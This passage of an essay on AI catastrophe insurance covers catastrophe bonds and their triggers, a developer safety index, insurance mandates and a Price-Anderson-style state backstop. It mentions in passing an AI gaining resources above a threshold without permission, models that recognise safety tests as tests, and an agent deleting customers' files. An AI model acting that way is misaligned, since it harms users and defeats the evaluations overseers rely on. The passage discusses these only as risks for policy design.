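This is more than the 6% to 10% that insurers suggested to Trout. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Reti and Weil call this amount of cover a starting point and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

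The bond also needs a trigger, a rule for when investors lose their money. Reti and Weil compare several:

- Court-awarded damages are an accurate measure of the harm, but victims and investors might wait years for a judgment.
- A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to resources above a set threshold without permission, would release the money quickly. It is hard to choose an event that reliably signals a catastrophe.
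- Total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which developer was at fault, but careful developers would share the cost of others' failures.

One proposal combines two triggers. A technical failure would move the money into a locked account, and a court would later decide whether to pay it out.

Someone still has to assess the developers. Investors can price a hurricane bond from a century of weather records, but the 2% for AI is a guess. If the true figure were 12%, investors who earned 12% a year would on average make nothing. Reti and Weil therefore propose an independent index that would score each developer's safety and determine part of what that developer pays each year. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research could supply some of the evidence. Whoever compiles the index would face the same obstacles as any underwriter, including redacted reports, tests that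 a model recognises as tests, and no catastrophes to check the scores against. The bond moves the bespoke assessment from an insurer to the index's compiler, which would lose no money if its scores were wrong.

They reply that investors' behaviour would be informative. If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the danger might be greater than developers or regulators assume. But buyers might also stay away because they couldn't judge the risk. That kind of doubt led underwriters in Kunreuther and colleagues' survey to charge more.

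The index would also give developers only a small financial reason to be safer. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year by moving from the worst rate to the best. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes. That is about $90 million a day, so the saving would equal about an hour of its revenue.

Investors may also hesitate because an AI catastrophe would probably cause AI shares to fall sharply, so they would lose money on the bond and on their shares at the same time. A hurricane rarely moves the stock market much, which is one reason investors like hurricane bonds. Reti and Weil point out that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. Those bets cost money, though, so investors would want a higher payment on the bond.

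### An insurance mandate

If developers don't want to buy insurance, the law could require them to. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout argues that a mandate covering every kind of loss up to a low limit would change little if it allowed captives, because each developer could meet it with its own captive. Trout prefers a mandate that covers only catastrophes, requires high limits and bars captives that insure nobody but their owner. This would push the major developers toward one specialised insurer.

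Trout leaves out routine losses because developers who cause them already lose customers, as when an agent keeps deleting customers' files. Developers get much less warning from the market about a disaster that has never happened, particularly if the victims would be people who never bought the product.

Mandatory insurance would also limit adverse selection, because careful developers could no longer leave the market. It would give underwriters more information too, since a developer that needed a policy to operate could hardly refuse to show its incident logs. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, reports that Anthropic has asked for mandatory checks on AI. If governments adopted them, insurers could use the results without bargaining for access.

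The hardest part is choosing the limit. If insurers are right that the market can't supply much more than $500 million of cover, a law that required $10 billion would amount to a ban unless a mutual or the government supplied the rest. A $500 million requirement would be feasible, but it would give an insurer almost no reason to worry about a trillion-dollar disaster, as the example of the judgment-proof developer showed.

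Trout also answers the objection that a mandate would crowd out direct regulation. Lawmakers might assume the insurer was handling AI safety and do nothing more themselves, which would be a serious mistake if the insurer proved as passive as some cyber insurers were. An insurer's inspections could add to a regulator's, as they do at nuclear plants, but AI insurers have no record that would justify relying on them alone.

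### A state backstop

Governments already back private insurance for terrorism and nuclear accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a US nuclear plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million of damages from an accident. After that, every US reactor operator must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, even if the accident happened at someone else's plant. With 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $16 billion. If damages exceed that, Congress has to decide what to do.

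The same rules would produce far less money for AI, because there are so few companies to share the cost. With six frontier developers in place of 95 reactors, the layers would total

$500 million + 6 × $166 million ≈ $1.5 billion

which is the size of Anthropic's copyright settlement. To reach $16 billion, each developer would have to promise about $2.6 billion. Anthropic could afford that today, but a smaller developer might not be able to.

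A government backstop lets insurers sell the lower layers of cover even though nobody knows how bad the worst case is. The insurer still has to estimate how often losses will reach its own layer, but the government bears the largest losses, about which the insurer knows least. The government can't price that risk either, but in return it can ask for incident reports and inspections, which a private insurer might not be able to demand.

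Trout also finds that insurance works best alongside rules that assign liability to one company, as nuclear law does. An exclusive liability rule makes that company pay for an accident even if others contributed to it, and a no-fault rule means the victims don't have to prove that the company was careless. Both rules would spare an AI insurer from guessing how courts will divide the blame. But if the frontier developer always paid, a downstream developer that removed the safeguards would have less reason to be careful.

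The main objection to a backstop is that it can make a disaster more likely. If taxpayers will pay for everything above $16 billion, a developer has little financial reason to prevent a $500 billion loss. The developer also gets that protection free, which subsidizes the most dangerous projects. The government could charge a fee, but a fair fee would depend on the same probability that insurers could not estimate.

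A government wouldn't necessarily save taxpayers money by making no plans for an AI catastrophe. Trout and colleagues suggest that one with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew their cover and businesses stopped work, as builders and airlines did after September 11. The government would probably step in, and it would have to negotiate the terms during the crisis. If it agreed the terms beforehand, it could require inspections that could help prevent a catastrophe.
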